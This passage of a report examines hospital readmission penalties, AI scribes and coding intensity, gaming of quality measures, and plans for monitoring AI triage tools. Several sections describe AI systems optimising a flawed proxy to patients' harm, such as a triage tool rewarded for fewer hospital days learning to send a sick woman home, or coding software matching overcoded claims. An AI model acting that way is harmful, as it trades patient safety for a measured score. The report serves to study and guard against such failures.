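| Yearly change in readmission rate | All diagnoses | First nine only |
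|---|---|---|
| Before the HRRP's announcement | −0.18 points | −0.17 points |
| Between announcement and first penalties | −1.22 points | −0.71 points |
| After penalties began | −0.44 points | −0.56 points |

With all diagnoses counted, the yearly fall sped up by 1.04 points after the announcement. With only the first nine counted, it sped up by 0.54 points, so the new format accounts for 48% of the apparent improvement. This estimate depends on the first nine diagnoses approximating what hospitals would have reported under the old format. In support of this, Ody and colleagues show that hospitals listed the diagnoses that most raised a patient's risk score near the top, both before and after the change.

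The format change can also explain why secondary diagnoses rose faster at HRRP hospitals. Their patients already had more diagnoses, so more of these patients had reached the old limit on how many could be recorded. Gaming the risk scores would also have been difficult. The scores exclude many diagnoses that appear only during the index stay, so a hospital would have had to exaggerate a patient's illnesses before she was admitted for heart failure.

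Even after this correction, readmissions for the targeted conditions fell by 1.35 points more than the earlier trend predicted. But they fell by a similar proportion for other conditions, and for the same conditions at small hospitals exempt from the penalties. Ody and colleagues conclude that the HRRP either had no effect or reduced readmissions everywhere by about half as much as earlier studies suggested. The effect of observation stays is additional, since Sabbatini and colleagues used only the first nine diagnoses when they showed that counting these stays more than halved the fall.

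Extra recorded diagnoses may be accurate. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* (Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) used 48 million discharges to test how much information they contained. In January 2011, the average number of recorded illness categories per patient jumped by 18%. The increase was almost the same for conditions with and without readmission penalties, which again suggests that the format caused it. Adding recorded illnesses to a model that predicts readmission raised its AUC by 3.8 percentage points before the change and by 4.7 points afterwards. The new codes therefore contained some real information about patients, but not very much for an 18% increase in recorded illness.

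Another result is harder to attribute to the format. After hospitals earned federal incentive payments for using electronic records, the number of illness categories recorded per patient rose by about 0.2 for the penalised conditions and fell very slightly for the others. Hospitals may have used their new software to respond to the penalties, or the software may just have had better templates for common heart and lung diseases.

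### From a conversation to a billing code

*Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, describes how a visit recorded by an AI scribe becomes a set of codes. The clinician reviews the scribe's draft note, then medical coders read the note and other records and assign the codes. Software that suggests codes to coders is already widely used, and newer tools may assign codes without a human coder.

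*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) describes one AI scribe, Abridge. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript. A second system writes the note from the transcript and the patient's earlier notes and existing diagnoses. A third looks for statements that the transcript doesn't support and corrects or removes them. In internal tests, it caught 97% of invented statements. The physician can compare any passage with the transcript and edit the note before signing it. Physicians who accepted AI text kept 83% of it unchanged on average.

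A diagnosis can enter a patient's record at several of these steps. Suppose the woman with heart failure sees her own doctor in March, and an old note mentions chronic kidney disease. The scribe copies the diagnosis into the new draft, the doctor signs, and the coding software suggests a code. If a hospital admits her in August, CMS will expect a higher chance of readmission. If she has the disease, the code makes her record more accurate. But if the old diagnosis came from one bad blood test during an infection, the hospital gets credit for an illness she doesn't have.

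### Whether AI scribes increase coding and billing

The strongest studies of AI scribes in clinical use measure billing, usually in relative value units, which reflect the work and expense of a service and largely determine the payment. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco. The 698 physicians who adopted a scribe billed 0.04 more units per visit and 1.81 more per week than those who did not. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week, which could account for much of the weekly increase. At Medicare's prices, the gain was worth $3,044 a year per physician. Insurers refused no more of the adopters' claims than before. Because physicians chose whether to use a scribe, the adopters may have differed from the others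 in other ways.

Aslim and colleagues found a much larger effect at a network of six hospitals. Physicians got access to Abridge at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Access raised monthly billed work by about 20%. Physicians saw five or six more patients a month and billed about three more visits at the two highest levels of complexity.

Aslim and colleagues say the extra complexity reflects care that physicians delivered, because the scribe records each visit more completely. This doesn't follow. If a physician always managed three illnesses in a visit but used to write down only one, a more complete note would raise the bill without any change in care. The higher bill might be correct, but it would reflect a change in coding rather than productivity. The additional visits are better evidence of additional work.

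Other figures vary widely. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports that one health system took in $1,004 more per provider per month, which over a year is about four times the San Francisco figure. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites two results that are more relevant to risk adjustment because they count diagnoses. At Riverside Health in Virginia, the scribe's vendor reported a 14% increase in recorded diagnoses per visit of the kind that raise Medicare Advantage payments. At Texas Oncology, recorded diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit.

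Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* is weaker evidence. At six health systems that had announced the use of AI scribes, the share of new patients' visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. But the analysis has no comparison group, scribes spread mostly near the end of that period, and new billing rules in 2021 changed how physicians choose a level. Trilliant Health's earlier work also found that visits had shifted towards higher levels in emergency departments, urgent care centres and physicians' offices across the country.

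AI scribes don't always make notes longer. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that emergency notes written with a scribe were 690 characters shorter, after adjustment for differences between patients. However, a shorter note can still contain more diagnoses.

None of these studies measured a hospital's readmission ratio. But CMS uses the previous year's outpatient claims to calculate the expected readmission rate, so a scribe that adds diagnoses in clinics would raise that rate for patients who later enter hospital. A hospital that buys the tool to save its doctors time, or to bill more, might unintentionally improve its readmission score.

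### Missed illness or upcoding

According to Axios, insurers and hospitals in a group convened by the Peterson Health Technology Institute agreed that coding intensity (the number and seriousness of the diagnoses and services recorded for similar patients) had risen, particularly as AI scribes spread. They disagree about why. Insurers blame upcoding, while vendors in LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026) say their tools correct years of under-documentation. Dai and colleagues accept that under-documentation is common, since busy clinicians leave out long-standing conditions and understate how complex their decisions were.

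The insurers mainly argue that recorded illness has risen without a matching rise in treatment. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* covers insurance plans with about 62 million members. The plans' inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and the association attributes roughly a fifth of that rise, or 1.8 percentage points, to more intensive coding without more care. Insurers usually pay a hospital more for a stay with serious secondary diagnoses, so hospitals have a reason to record them regardless of the effect on the readmission score.

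The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* reports, for example, that many patients diagnosed with anaemia after childbirth never received treatments such as blood transfusions. This mismatch is suspicious but not conclusive, because mild anaemia is a real illness that may need only iron tablets. A blood test result would show whether a patient was anaemic, but insurance claims normally contain only the diagnosis code. The association also infers the role of AI from the pattern of diagnoses, so its estimate of $2.3 billion in AI-related spending is much less certain than the mismatch.

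The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated and points out that patients are getting older. Ageing can't easily explain the whole pattern, because patients are ageing nearly everywhere, but HealthLeaders reports that the growth in the insurers' data was concentrated in 10% of hospitals. This concentration doesn't prove upcoding, since those hospitals might have had the worst records before and then bought software that fixed them.

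Comparing the recording of a visit with the signed note would give better evidence. If the patient and doctor discussed kidney disease that earlier notes left out, the scribe recorded a missed illness. If the diagnosis appears only because the software copied it from an earlier note, someone needs to check the original test. It would also help to know which diagnoses a tool removes, because a tool that corrects records should delete unsupported diagnoses as well as add missing ones. One that almost never deletes anything has probably been set up to raise revenue.

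Later outcomes provide another check. Suppose patients with recorded kidney disease have a 25% chance of readmission and similar patients without it have an 18% chance. If a scribe adds diagnoses of kidney disease that doctors had missed, those patients' readmission rate should be closer to 25%. If it is 18%, the new diagnoses add nothing to the prediction. This wouldn't establish fraud, because some of the diagnoses may be true but mild. But false diagnoses and unusually mild ones have much the same effect on the readmission score, because both give the hospital credit for more risk than its patients have.

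Recordings may not last long enough for the first comparison. The hospital network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps audio and transcripts for 30 days, and GAO notes that some tools may not store them at all. Insurers are already responding without an answer. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically lowered many bills for complex visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supports them. Dai and colleagues expect such responses to erase much of the early gain, so late adopters would face lower payments without having received the temporary profit. CMS's refitting of its readmission model on national data similarly disadvantages hospitals that are slow to code more.

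### False waiting times at the Department of Veterans Affairs

Coding disputes are hard to settle because the diagnoses that coders add can be true. In the 2014 waiting-list scandal at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), by contrast, staff recorded waiting times that were plainly false. The VA, which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces, had set a target for how soon patients should get an appointment, and managers' performance reviews depended partly on meeting it.

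The VA's inspector general found that staff in Phoenix, Arizona, had left many veterans off the official electronic waiting list, and that schedulers had entered the date of the first free appointment as the date the veteran wanted. If a veteran asked on June 1 to see a doctor as soon as possible and got an appointment on August 10, a scheduler who recorded August 10 as his preferred date would make his official wait zero days. Eric Shinseki, the secretary of veterans affairs, resigned over the scandal. The inspector general found clinically significant delays in care but could not conclusively establish that they had caused deaths.

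People did this scheduling without AI, but an automated system using their records would inherit the false wait times. If the VA had used those records to predict which clinics needed more doctors, the clinics with the most heavily falsified waits could have appeared to need the fewest.

### How false records hide a model's errors

Developers usually set aside some of a hospital's records to test a model trained on the rest. This can detect whether the model has memorised its training data, but not an error common to both sets of records.

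Suppose a hospital's records list 100 patients with heart failure. Eighty have it, and their chance of readmission is 30%. The other 20 have swollen ankles from another cause, and their chance is 10%. Of the 100 patients, 26 return (24 plus 2), so a model trained only on the recorded diagnosis predicts a 26% risk for each of them. When the developer tests it on other records with the same mix of errors, 26% return again and the model looks perfectly calibrated. But it has underestimated the risk for everyone who has heart failure. If the hospital phones patients with a predicted risk of 28% or more after discharge, none of the 80 gets a call.

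The error shows up differently if the false diagnoses enter the records after the model is trained. A model trained on older, accurate records would give all 100 patients a 30% risk and predict 30 readmissions. Only 26 happen, so the hospital appears to have prevented four. Successful follow-up calls can produce the same numbers, and a hospital can't tell from the readmission records alone whether the calls or the false diagnoses explain the difference.

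Coding software has a similar weakness. GAO cites one developer's statement that its software assigned codes with more than 95% accuracy. If accuracy means agreement with human coders' codes, software trained on an overcoding hospital's claims could score above 95% by overcoding in the same way, and its score would fall if it correctly left out an unsupported diagnosis that the coders had included.

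*Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated hospital in which this gap is visible. Each simulated patient has a true level of complexity, which determines the care they need, and a coded level, which determines the payment. Under profit pressure, the simulated staff recorded patients as more complex than they were. With some combinations of financial and quality incentives, measured performance moved in the opposite direction to true outcomes. The researchers could see this because the simulation stored both levels for each patient, whereas a real hospital's database contains only the coded one.

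AI scribes can repeat errors without being retrained. Abridge's models don't update automatically from physicians' edits, so mistakes can't spread that way. But the scribe uses earlier notes when it writes a new one, so a wrong diagnosis from March can reappear in June and August. A reviewer would then find three matching notes and might reasonably treat them as confirmation, though all three depend on the same blood test. Tracing each entry to its source and date, as the checking program in LeakBench did, would reveal the copying but not whether the original diagnosis was right.

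The main defence is the physician who signs the note. Aslim and colleagues found that as physicians gained experience, they accepted more of the AI's text and rated the notes slightly higher. The researchers interpret this as growing skill and trust, but the same pattern would appear if physicians were checking less carefully. Acceptance rates and star ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, because both come from the physicians whose checking is in question.

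## Better measures, audits and trials as safeguards

If auditors stop a hospital from exaggerating its patients' illnesses, the hospital still profits from a better score and may find another way to get one. Wang and colleagues call this "pressure migration" and show how it can happen in Medi-Sim, their simulated hospital.

### How simulated staff respond to new rules

In Medi-Sim, an administrator sets the rules on pay, audits, capacity and bonuses. Care teams then respond in five ways:

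- Coding: they record a patient as more complex than she is.
- Selection: they accept simple cases and refuse complex ones.
- Delay: they put off an expensive patient even when a bed is free.
- Effort: they treat patients more or less intensively.
- Triage: they accept, defer or refuse each patient, and decide whether to request a bed.

The teams compete for a bonus based on a performance score:

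score = *w*₁ × health − *w*₂ × waiting − *w*₃ × refusals − *w*₄ × cost.

The default weights are 1.0 for health, 0.5 each for waiting and refusals, and 0.3 for cost. With these weights, the score can favor patients who benefit less from treatment. Suppose a complex patient gains 1.0 units of health at a cost of 4, and a simple one gains 0.6 at a cost of 1. If waiting and refusals are equal, the complex patient adds −0.2 to the score and the simple one adds 0.3.

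Wang and colleagues raised the chance of an audit in a version of the hospital whose staff weigh money and quality equally. Upcoding fell from 63.6% to 0.1%, but the teams' preference for simpler patients more than doubled, which a check of the bills alone would have missed.

Larger bonuses made the score more misleading. The correlation between teams' scores and their patients' true health was negative even with no bonus pool (−0.447) and fell to −0.839 with the largest, so high-scoring teams tended to achieve less for their patients. Treated patients didn't necessarily fare much worse, since their average health varied only between 0.95 and 1.02 across all the incentives tested. Much of the harm probably fell on complex patients who waited for care or never received it. When staff weighed money and quality equally, teams delayed 29% of complex patients and 1% of simple ones.

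In a final experiment, a language model repeatedly rewrote the hospital's rules, short programs that a person can read line by line. The search scored the rules on a mix of funds and reputation, with penalties for upcoding, refusals and unsafe waits. The table shows results from fresh simulation runs.

| Policy | Upcoding | Refusals | Average wait | Funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking | 75.8% | 6.8% | 1.78 | 7,288 |
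| Best starting policy | 0% | 5.8% | 1.67 | 5,446 |
| After the search | 0% | 3.3% | 1.73 | 5,481 |

Unlike the profit-seeking policy, the policy found by the search did no upcoding. It also had half as many refusals and three-quarters of the funds. Compared with the best starting policy, which also did no upcoding, the search reduced refusals but made waits slightly longer.

The search could also edit the simulated staff's decision rules, which no real administrator can do. Wang and colleagues attribute the absence of upcoding to a 100-point penalty in the coder's decision rule for overstating a patient's complexity by more than 0.20. A hospital could build that limit into coding software, though not into a human coder, if the software had some independent evidence of how ill the patient was.

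Medi-Sim uses simulated patients, and nobody has calibrated it to a real hospital. It reproduces the direction of nine known patterns from health economics, but not their size. Its simulated staff follow fixed formulas, so they can't invent a response beyond the five built in, as English hospitals did when they called trolleys beds. The simulator is therefore more useful for identifying what to watch after a rule changes than for predicting how much will change.

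### Counting days in hospital

One answer to the use of observation in place of admission is to count both. CMS does this with a measure called excess days in acute care. The heart failure version counts the days patients spend in emergency visits, observation stays and unplanned readmissions within 30 days of discharge, according to the National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 2880*. CMS compares the total with the number it would expect for similar patients.

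Suppose doctors keep 30 returning patients under observation for two days each instead of admitting them for the same time. The readmission rate falls, but the total stays at 60 days, so the hospital gains nothing from relabeling the stays if the measure counts days.

A hospital judged on excess days can still gain by providing less care. Suppose the woman with heart failure comes back breathless on day 10, an emergency visit counts as half a day, and any later admission would last five days. Admitting her now for four days adds four days. Keeping her under observation for two days, with a 10% chance of later admission, adds 2.5 days on average. Sending her home from the emergency department, with a 30% chance of later admission, adds 2. A triage system rewarded for fewer excess days would learn to send her home.

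Like the readmission rate, the measure misses deaths at home, returns after day 30 and patients whose first stay was under observation. The National Quality Forum's *CSAC Memo* (2021) raises the possibility that hospitals might also respond by keeping patients longer the first time. This is good care for patients who aren't yet stable, and Medicare's single payment per stay gives hospitals a reason not to keep stable patients longer.

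In its July 2026 rule, CMS added Medicare Advantage patients to the heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia versions of the measure, and shortened the period they cover from three years to two. Both changes apply from fiscal 2028, and a diabetes version follows in fiscal 2029. The measure belongs to a reporting programme, so a hospital loses a quarter of its annual payment increase if it fails to meet the programme's requirements, but faces no penalty for a bad result.

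Because the measure carries no penalty, hospitals have less reason to improve their scores, but also less reason to game them. It may therefore work best as a check on the readmission rate. If a hospital's excess readmission ratio falls while its excess days stay level or rise, someone should review what happened to the patients who came back.

### Choosing balancing measures

A balancing measure is most useful when someone names the expected side effect before the results arrive, because among dozens of measures, a few will always get worse by chance. *Association of Pathways to Success Launch With Quality* is a good model. It examines Medicare's Shared Savings Program, in which groups of doctors and hospitals can share in the money they save. The researchers paired a measure the program targets, heart failure admissions, with one it doesn't, emergency visits for heart failure that didn't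 lead to admission. They expected the admissions to fall and the emergency visits to rise.

Deaths, the main balancing measure for readmissions, already affect payment. Hospital Value-Based Purchasing withholds 2% of hospitals' base payments and redistributes the money according to scores that include 30-day death rates. CMS is revising five of these rates in the same way as excess days, but the new versions won't affect payments until fiscal 2032. The effect on payment, like the penalty per death in the example of the three discharge policies, deters harm only if it is large enough.

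Like the national death rate, a hospital's overall death rate is too blunt to reveal harm to a small group. Suppose 10,000 patients leave hospital and 850 die within 30 days. Another 900 come back to the emergency department and go home again, and nine of them die within a week. If stricter admission decisions cause two more deaths in that group, the overall count rises by 0.2%, too little to notice, while the count among patients sent home from the emergency department rises by 22%. The two extra deaths could still be chance, but a doctor could read all eleven charts.

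Missed diagnoses are harder to count because the patient may seek care elsewhere. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviews four studies of rule-based tools that advise patients before they see a clinician. Researchers in a Dutch study of one such app recruited 4,456 users but could evaluate safety for only 126. A hospital that counts only the patients who return to its own emergency department has a similar gap in its data, which it can narrow by using insurers' claims or regional records.

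Reporting results by patient group can expose errors that the average hides. Suppose a triage tool rates 95% of 900 English-speaking patients correctly and 75% of 100 patients who need an interpreter. Its overall accuracy is 93%, and it would stay at 93% if the first group's accuracy rose by one percentage point and the second's fell by nine. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that averages can hide such errors and that true outcomes take a long time to arrive. Small groups have both problems, because a hospital may need a year of data to tell a real difference from noise.

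### Design choices in the software

Software design can prevent some of the harm that a balancing measure would reveal only after it had happened. If a tool optimizes a weighted sum of speed and safety, a large enough gain in speed can make up for any loss of safety. A hard limit prevents that trade. A hospital could, for example, forbid the tool to lower the urgency of any patient with chest pain and low blood pressure, however long the queue. Doctor-R1's overriding penalty for unsafe replies works on the same principle.

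Hard limits catch only the harms that someone thought to list. They can also be too permissive, since a rule against overstating complexity by more than 0.20 permits an overstatement of 0.19. A long list of limits can flag too many patients. If half the waiting room meets some condition for high urgency, the tool can no longer pick out the patients who most need to be seen first.

Rewarding outcomes instead of proxies can still favour the wrong decision if the outcome is measured over too short a period. One possible outcome measure is the number of days a patient spends alive and out of hospital. Suppose the breathless woman has 20 days left in the 30-day period and would spend four of them in hospital if admitted. If going home carries an extra 10% risk of dying that night, she loses two days on average (10% of 20), so the reward favours sending her home. Over a year, the same risk loses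 her about 36 days, so the reward favours admission. A longer period corrects the incentive, but the system has to wait a year for each result, and many other events will have affected the patient by then.

Designers can also keep payment data out of clinical triage. In all three of Medi-Sim's final programs, including the one the researchers optimised for welfare, the rule for accepting a patient still includes a term for profit margin. A real triage tool has no clinical need for that term. Removing the patient's insurer from the inputs isn't enough, because age alone identifies most Medicare patients. Designers also can't always remove the date of the last discharge, since a fever means something different a week after surgery. The reward has to exclude payment too. The paired-record test, which changes only the insurer or the discharge date, can show whether any influence remains.

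A second model can also be used to hide the first one's doubtful predictions from staff. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* tested this for emergency triage and discharge, using data from two hospitals and simulated human decisions, and found that it can improve the joint performance of staff and software. However, it would do little about a bad label. The study's discharge model, for example, used return to the emergency department within 30 days as its label, which leaves out deaths at home.

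### Tests for gaming in the records

A fixed cut-off makes gaming easier to detect, because patients' health shouldn't change abruptly at that point. *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* applies this idea to 19,815 observation stays at 419 hospitals, all by heart failure patients 6 to 55 days after discharge. It uses regression discontinuity to look for a jump in the length of these stays at day 30. The researchers excluded stays at a different hospital from the original one, because a different hospital would have less reason to avoid a readmission.

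A hospital can run a simpler test on its own admissions. Suppose it admits 40 returning patients on days 28 to 30 and 62 on days 31 to 33. If returning patients were equally likely to be admitted in either period, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. That is suspicious for one hospital, but among 25 honest hospitals, about one would show such a split by chance.

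The day of the week can also cause a false alarm about gaming. For a patient discharged on a Friday, day 30 is a Sunday and day 31 is a Monday, when clinics reopen and send patients to hospital. If many patients leave on Fridays, admissions will rise on day 31 even without gaming. Days 23 and 24 are also a Sunday and a Monday for these patients, so a much larger rise on day 31 than on day 24 is better evidence of gaming.

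A cluster of departures at hour four needs to be interpreted even more carefully. In England, the patients in the cluster were those whose treatment the target had changed, and their mortality fell. Reviewers can therefore use the test to choose which records to read, but not to determine whether those patients were harmed. The test also misses a general reluctance to admit patients, because that doesn't depend on the four-hour cut-off.

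Blind chart review can help with both problems. Suppose two doctors from outside the department read the records of 200 heart failure patients whom it sent home, half before day 30 and half after. The copies omit the discharge date, the insurer, the software's advice and everything that happened later. Later events are removed because a reviewer who knows that a patient died will tend to find the decision careless. If the doctors judge that 20 patients in the first group and eight in the second needed a bed, the payment rule has probably influenced decisions. If they find 20 in each group, the department may be turning away too many people regardless of the date. The review can't cover patients whom a phone system directed elsewhere or symptoms that nobody wrote down.

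Auditors can check for upcoding by comparing coded severity with clinical severity. Hospitals have no record of true complexity, but blood tests and vital signs reflect it better than billing codes do. For example, if the share of heart failure patients with coded kidney disease rises from 30% to 42% in a year while the share whose blood tests show it stays near 30%, the extra codes need checking. If both shares rise, the patients may be sicker, or doctors may be testing more of them. The comparison doesn't work for conditions such as depression, which have no blood test. Medi-Sim also suggests looking at the patients the hospital refused or transferred, in case accurate coding has made it less willing to take complex patients.

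### Silent running, phased introduction and randomised trials

Tests on old records can't show how a tool will perform on next month's patients. In silent running, the software makes predictions about current patients, but staff don't see the predictions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted the length of 1,052 stays at admission. Because clinicians couldn't see the predictions, they couldn't time discharges to match them, which naviHealth's staff allegedly had to do with nH Predict.

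Running a model silently, without letting it influence care, can reveal leakage, missing inputs and poor calibration, but not what staff will do with the output, which is where many distortions begin. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes an Amsterdam model that silently scores each day's cardiology outpatients in preparation for a randomised evaluation.

Silent running can also provide a comparison group. In a Mount Sinai study of 2,740 patients on four hospital units, software created alerts for two groups but sent them to staff for only one. The researchers could then compare flagged patients across the two groups, although they hadn't assigned patients at random. A trial of CONCERN, a warning system based on nurses' notes, has a similar design, according to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah.

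If a tool is already in use, researchers can also compare patients just above its alert threshold with very similar patients just below it, who don't trigger an alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this method, called regression discontinuity, on four wards of one hospital. It gives good evidence about patients near the threshold, but little about the sickest. The study's main outcome was escalation of care, such as a call to the rapid response team or a transfer to intensive care. An alert should increase escalation, but an increase doesn't show that patients' health improved.

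RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey uses the same software, the Epic Deterioration Index, in patient care and has measured deaths. The index recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts a rapid response team when the patient reaches the highest risk category. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a committee first studied how often alerts fired at the flagship hospital, and for which patients, and corrected the system's oversensitivity. RWJBarnabas then extended the programme to its other ten hospitals.

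Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports results for 23,132 high-risk patients. The share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Rapid response teams attended 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care didn't rise significantly. A hospital that judged the tool by staff time alone would have counted the extra calls and missed the fall in deaths.

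The fall in deaths probably overstates the programme's effect. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures but by 18% after adjustment for risk, which suggests that the later patients were somewhat less ill. Adjustment can't remove every difference between the patients, or account for improvements in care that would have happened anyway. The measure also counts only deaths in hospital, so earlier transfers to a hospice could lower it. Deaths within 30 days would be a useful balancing measure. The researchers credit staff training and the whole response system as well as the algorithm, so another hospital shouldn't expect the same result from the software alone.

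Randomisation would deal with most of these doubts. If a group of hospitals can't all start using a tool at once, they lose little by drawing lots for the order, and those still waiting provide a fair comparison for those that have started. Randomising individual patients works less well for triage because they share a queue. If the tool moves one patient forward, another waits longer, so the tool can look good partly because it has harmed the comparison group. Randomising whole weeks or departments largely avoids this.

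### A monitoring plan for a triage tool

A hospital group that wants to try a tool for suggesting urgency levels to triage nurses can't assume that the vendor has a plan for monitoring it, whatever legal duties apply. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had such a plan.

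The main measure is under-triage of critical illness, defined here as assigning a low urgency level to someone who dies or enters intensive care within 72 hours. Assume that 1% of patients become critically ill and that nurses currently rate 15% of those too low. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* reports that 14.5% to 33% of patients are mis-triaged, in either direction, under existing systems. Some error is therefore normal, and the fair comparison is with the nurses' current performance.

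For the first three months, the tool rates patients but the nurses don't see its ratings. About 546 of the 54,600 patients become critically ill, and the hospital compares the tool's rating of each with the nurse's. If the tool rated more of them too low than the nurses did, it doesn't go live.

A randomised trial runs for the next six months. In each pair of weeks, a coin toss decides which week the nurses see the tool's suggestions. No other procedures change, and staff measure every outcome the same way in both weeks.

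| Measure | Comparison | Threshold for action | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically ill patients rated too low | Weeks without the tool | Pause at 14 or more in a week | Senior emergency doctor, weekly |
| Deaths within seven days of going home | Weeks without the tool | Pause if blind reviewers find that the tool's advice contributed to a death | Two outside doctors, every case |
| Time to treatment for critically ill patients | Weeks without the tool | Pause if the median is ten minutes longer over four weeks of use | Safety team, monthly |
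| Under-triage by age, sex, ethnicity and language | The same group without the tool | Review charts if a group's rate is 1.5 times as high | Safety team, monthly |
| Nurses' overrides | The tool's first month of use | Review charts if the rate doubles or halves | Senior nurse, weekly |
| Paired records that differ only in insurer or discharge date | Each other | Pause if urgency differs consistently | Software safety lead, before each update |

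The weekly threshold of 14 is based on the expected number of under-triaged patients. With 4,200 visits a week, 42 patients become critically ill and nurses rate about six of them too low. If the tool makes no difference, there is about a 7% chance that random variation will trigger a pause during its 13 weeks of use. If it doubles the rate of under-triage, there is roughly a 77% chance of a pause within the first three weeks. A lower threshold would catch harm sooner but cause more unnecessary pauses. The other numbers in the table are judgements that each hospital has to make for itself. There is even less evidence for setting thresholds for tools built on language models, and *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) leaves hospitals to define error thresholds as they gain experience.

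The override rate needs both an upper and a lower threshold, because a rising rate may mean that the tool is getting worse and a falling rate may mean that nurses have stopped checking it. The reviewers also have to distinguish a change in patients from a change in the tool's performance, and Dolin and colleagues recommend testing for each separately. For example, a flu outbreak may double the number of feverish patients without making the tool less accurate.

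*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) assigns this work to senior clinicians and safety teams, who meet on a schedule and after an incident, a sudden shift in performance or a software update. Before launch, the hospital's leaders should state in writing what would cause them to shut the system down, a question included in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). The senior doctor on duty should be able to pause the tool without asking anyone. A committee whose members aren't responsible for waiting times should decide whether to restart it, because the tool may have shortened the queue but missed more illness.

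Even if the six-month trial finds no rise in under-triage, it could have missed one. With about 546 critically ill patients in each arm, it has roughly an 85% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 22%, but only about a 27% chance of detecting a rise to 18%. That smaller rise would mean 16 more critically ill patients rated too low during the tool's 13 weeks of use. The hospital could extend the trial or pool its results with those of other hospitals that use the same tool. If it adopts the tool permanently, it could switch the suggestions off in a few randomly chosen weeks each year to keep a comparison group and some records that the tool hasn't influenced. Switching them off would be harder to justify if the trial shows that the tool saves lives.

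## Hospital oversight, regulation and responsibility

The monitoring plan for the triage tool gives every task to someone inside the hospital. If reviewers find that the tool under-triages patients, they have to work out why, and the cause may be a choice made outside the hospital, such as the vendor's training label or Medicare's payment formula.

### Who can see and correct a badly chosen objective

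Suppose a hospital buys a tool that recommends which returning patients to admit, and the vendor trained the tool to minimise readmissions. Five parties could notice the problem, but each usually sees only part of it.

| Party | Usually knows | Often doesn't know | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The label or reward, and the training data | What later happens to patients, and what targets staff work to | The model |
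| Hospital committee | Local targets and the alarm threshold | Exactly what the label counts | The purchase, the contract and the threshold |
| Clinician | The patient | The label, and why the threshold is where it is | One decision at a time |
| Payer | How it defines the measure, and what hospitals bill | Which software a hospital uses, and how | The measure and the money attached to it |
| Regulator | What the manufacturer submits | Local thresholds and staff targets | Whether the vendor may sell the tool, and on what terms |

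Only the vendor can readily replace a bad label, but a hospital committee can often correct a bad threshold in an afternoon. If a ward has a readmission target because of Medicare's penalty, the hospital can drop the target, but only CMS or Congress can change the penalty.

Each party can also shift responsibility to another. The vendor accurately predicted the outcome its customers asked about, the committee bought a tool with a high AUC, a doctor signed every order, and CMS never told anyone to buy the software. Responsibility can be just as spread out within one hospital. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 74% of US hospitals using predictive AI held more than one group or person accountable for evaluating it, and about a quarter named four. They compare this to banks, where operational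 staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the same models. Several checks can catch more errors, but only if no reviewer assumes that another has already asked about the label. A hospital could avoid that assumption by making one named person responsible for finding out what each tool was optimised for.

### Where clinicians' power to overrule a tool fails

Vendors and hospitals often describe the clinician as the final safeguard, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says automation bias can lead people to follow bad advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared. It adds that the bias increases when a decision is urgent, since there is less time to consider anything else.

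Workload makes checking hard to sustain even for a nurse who knows this. If one recommendation in 100 is dangerously low and a proper check takes three minutes, she will spend about five hours checking for every error she finds. The queue grows while she checks, and the department's waiting-time figures include the delay but not the error she caught. Staff targets add to the pressure. Case managers at naviHealth reportedly faced discipline for departing from nH Predict's projections.

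A clinician also can't overrule advice about a patient she never sees, such as one a model left off the call list. And she may overlook the same things as the tool, as doctors seem to have done in the care-management programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

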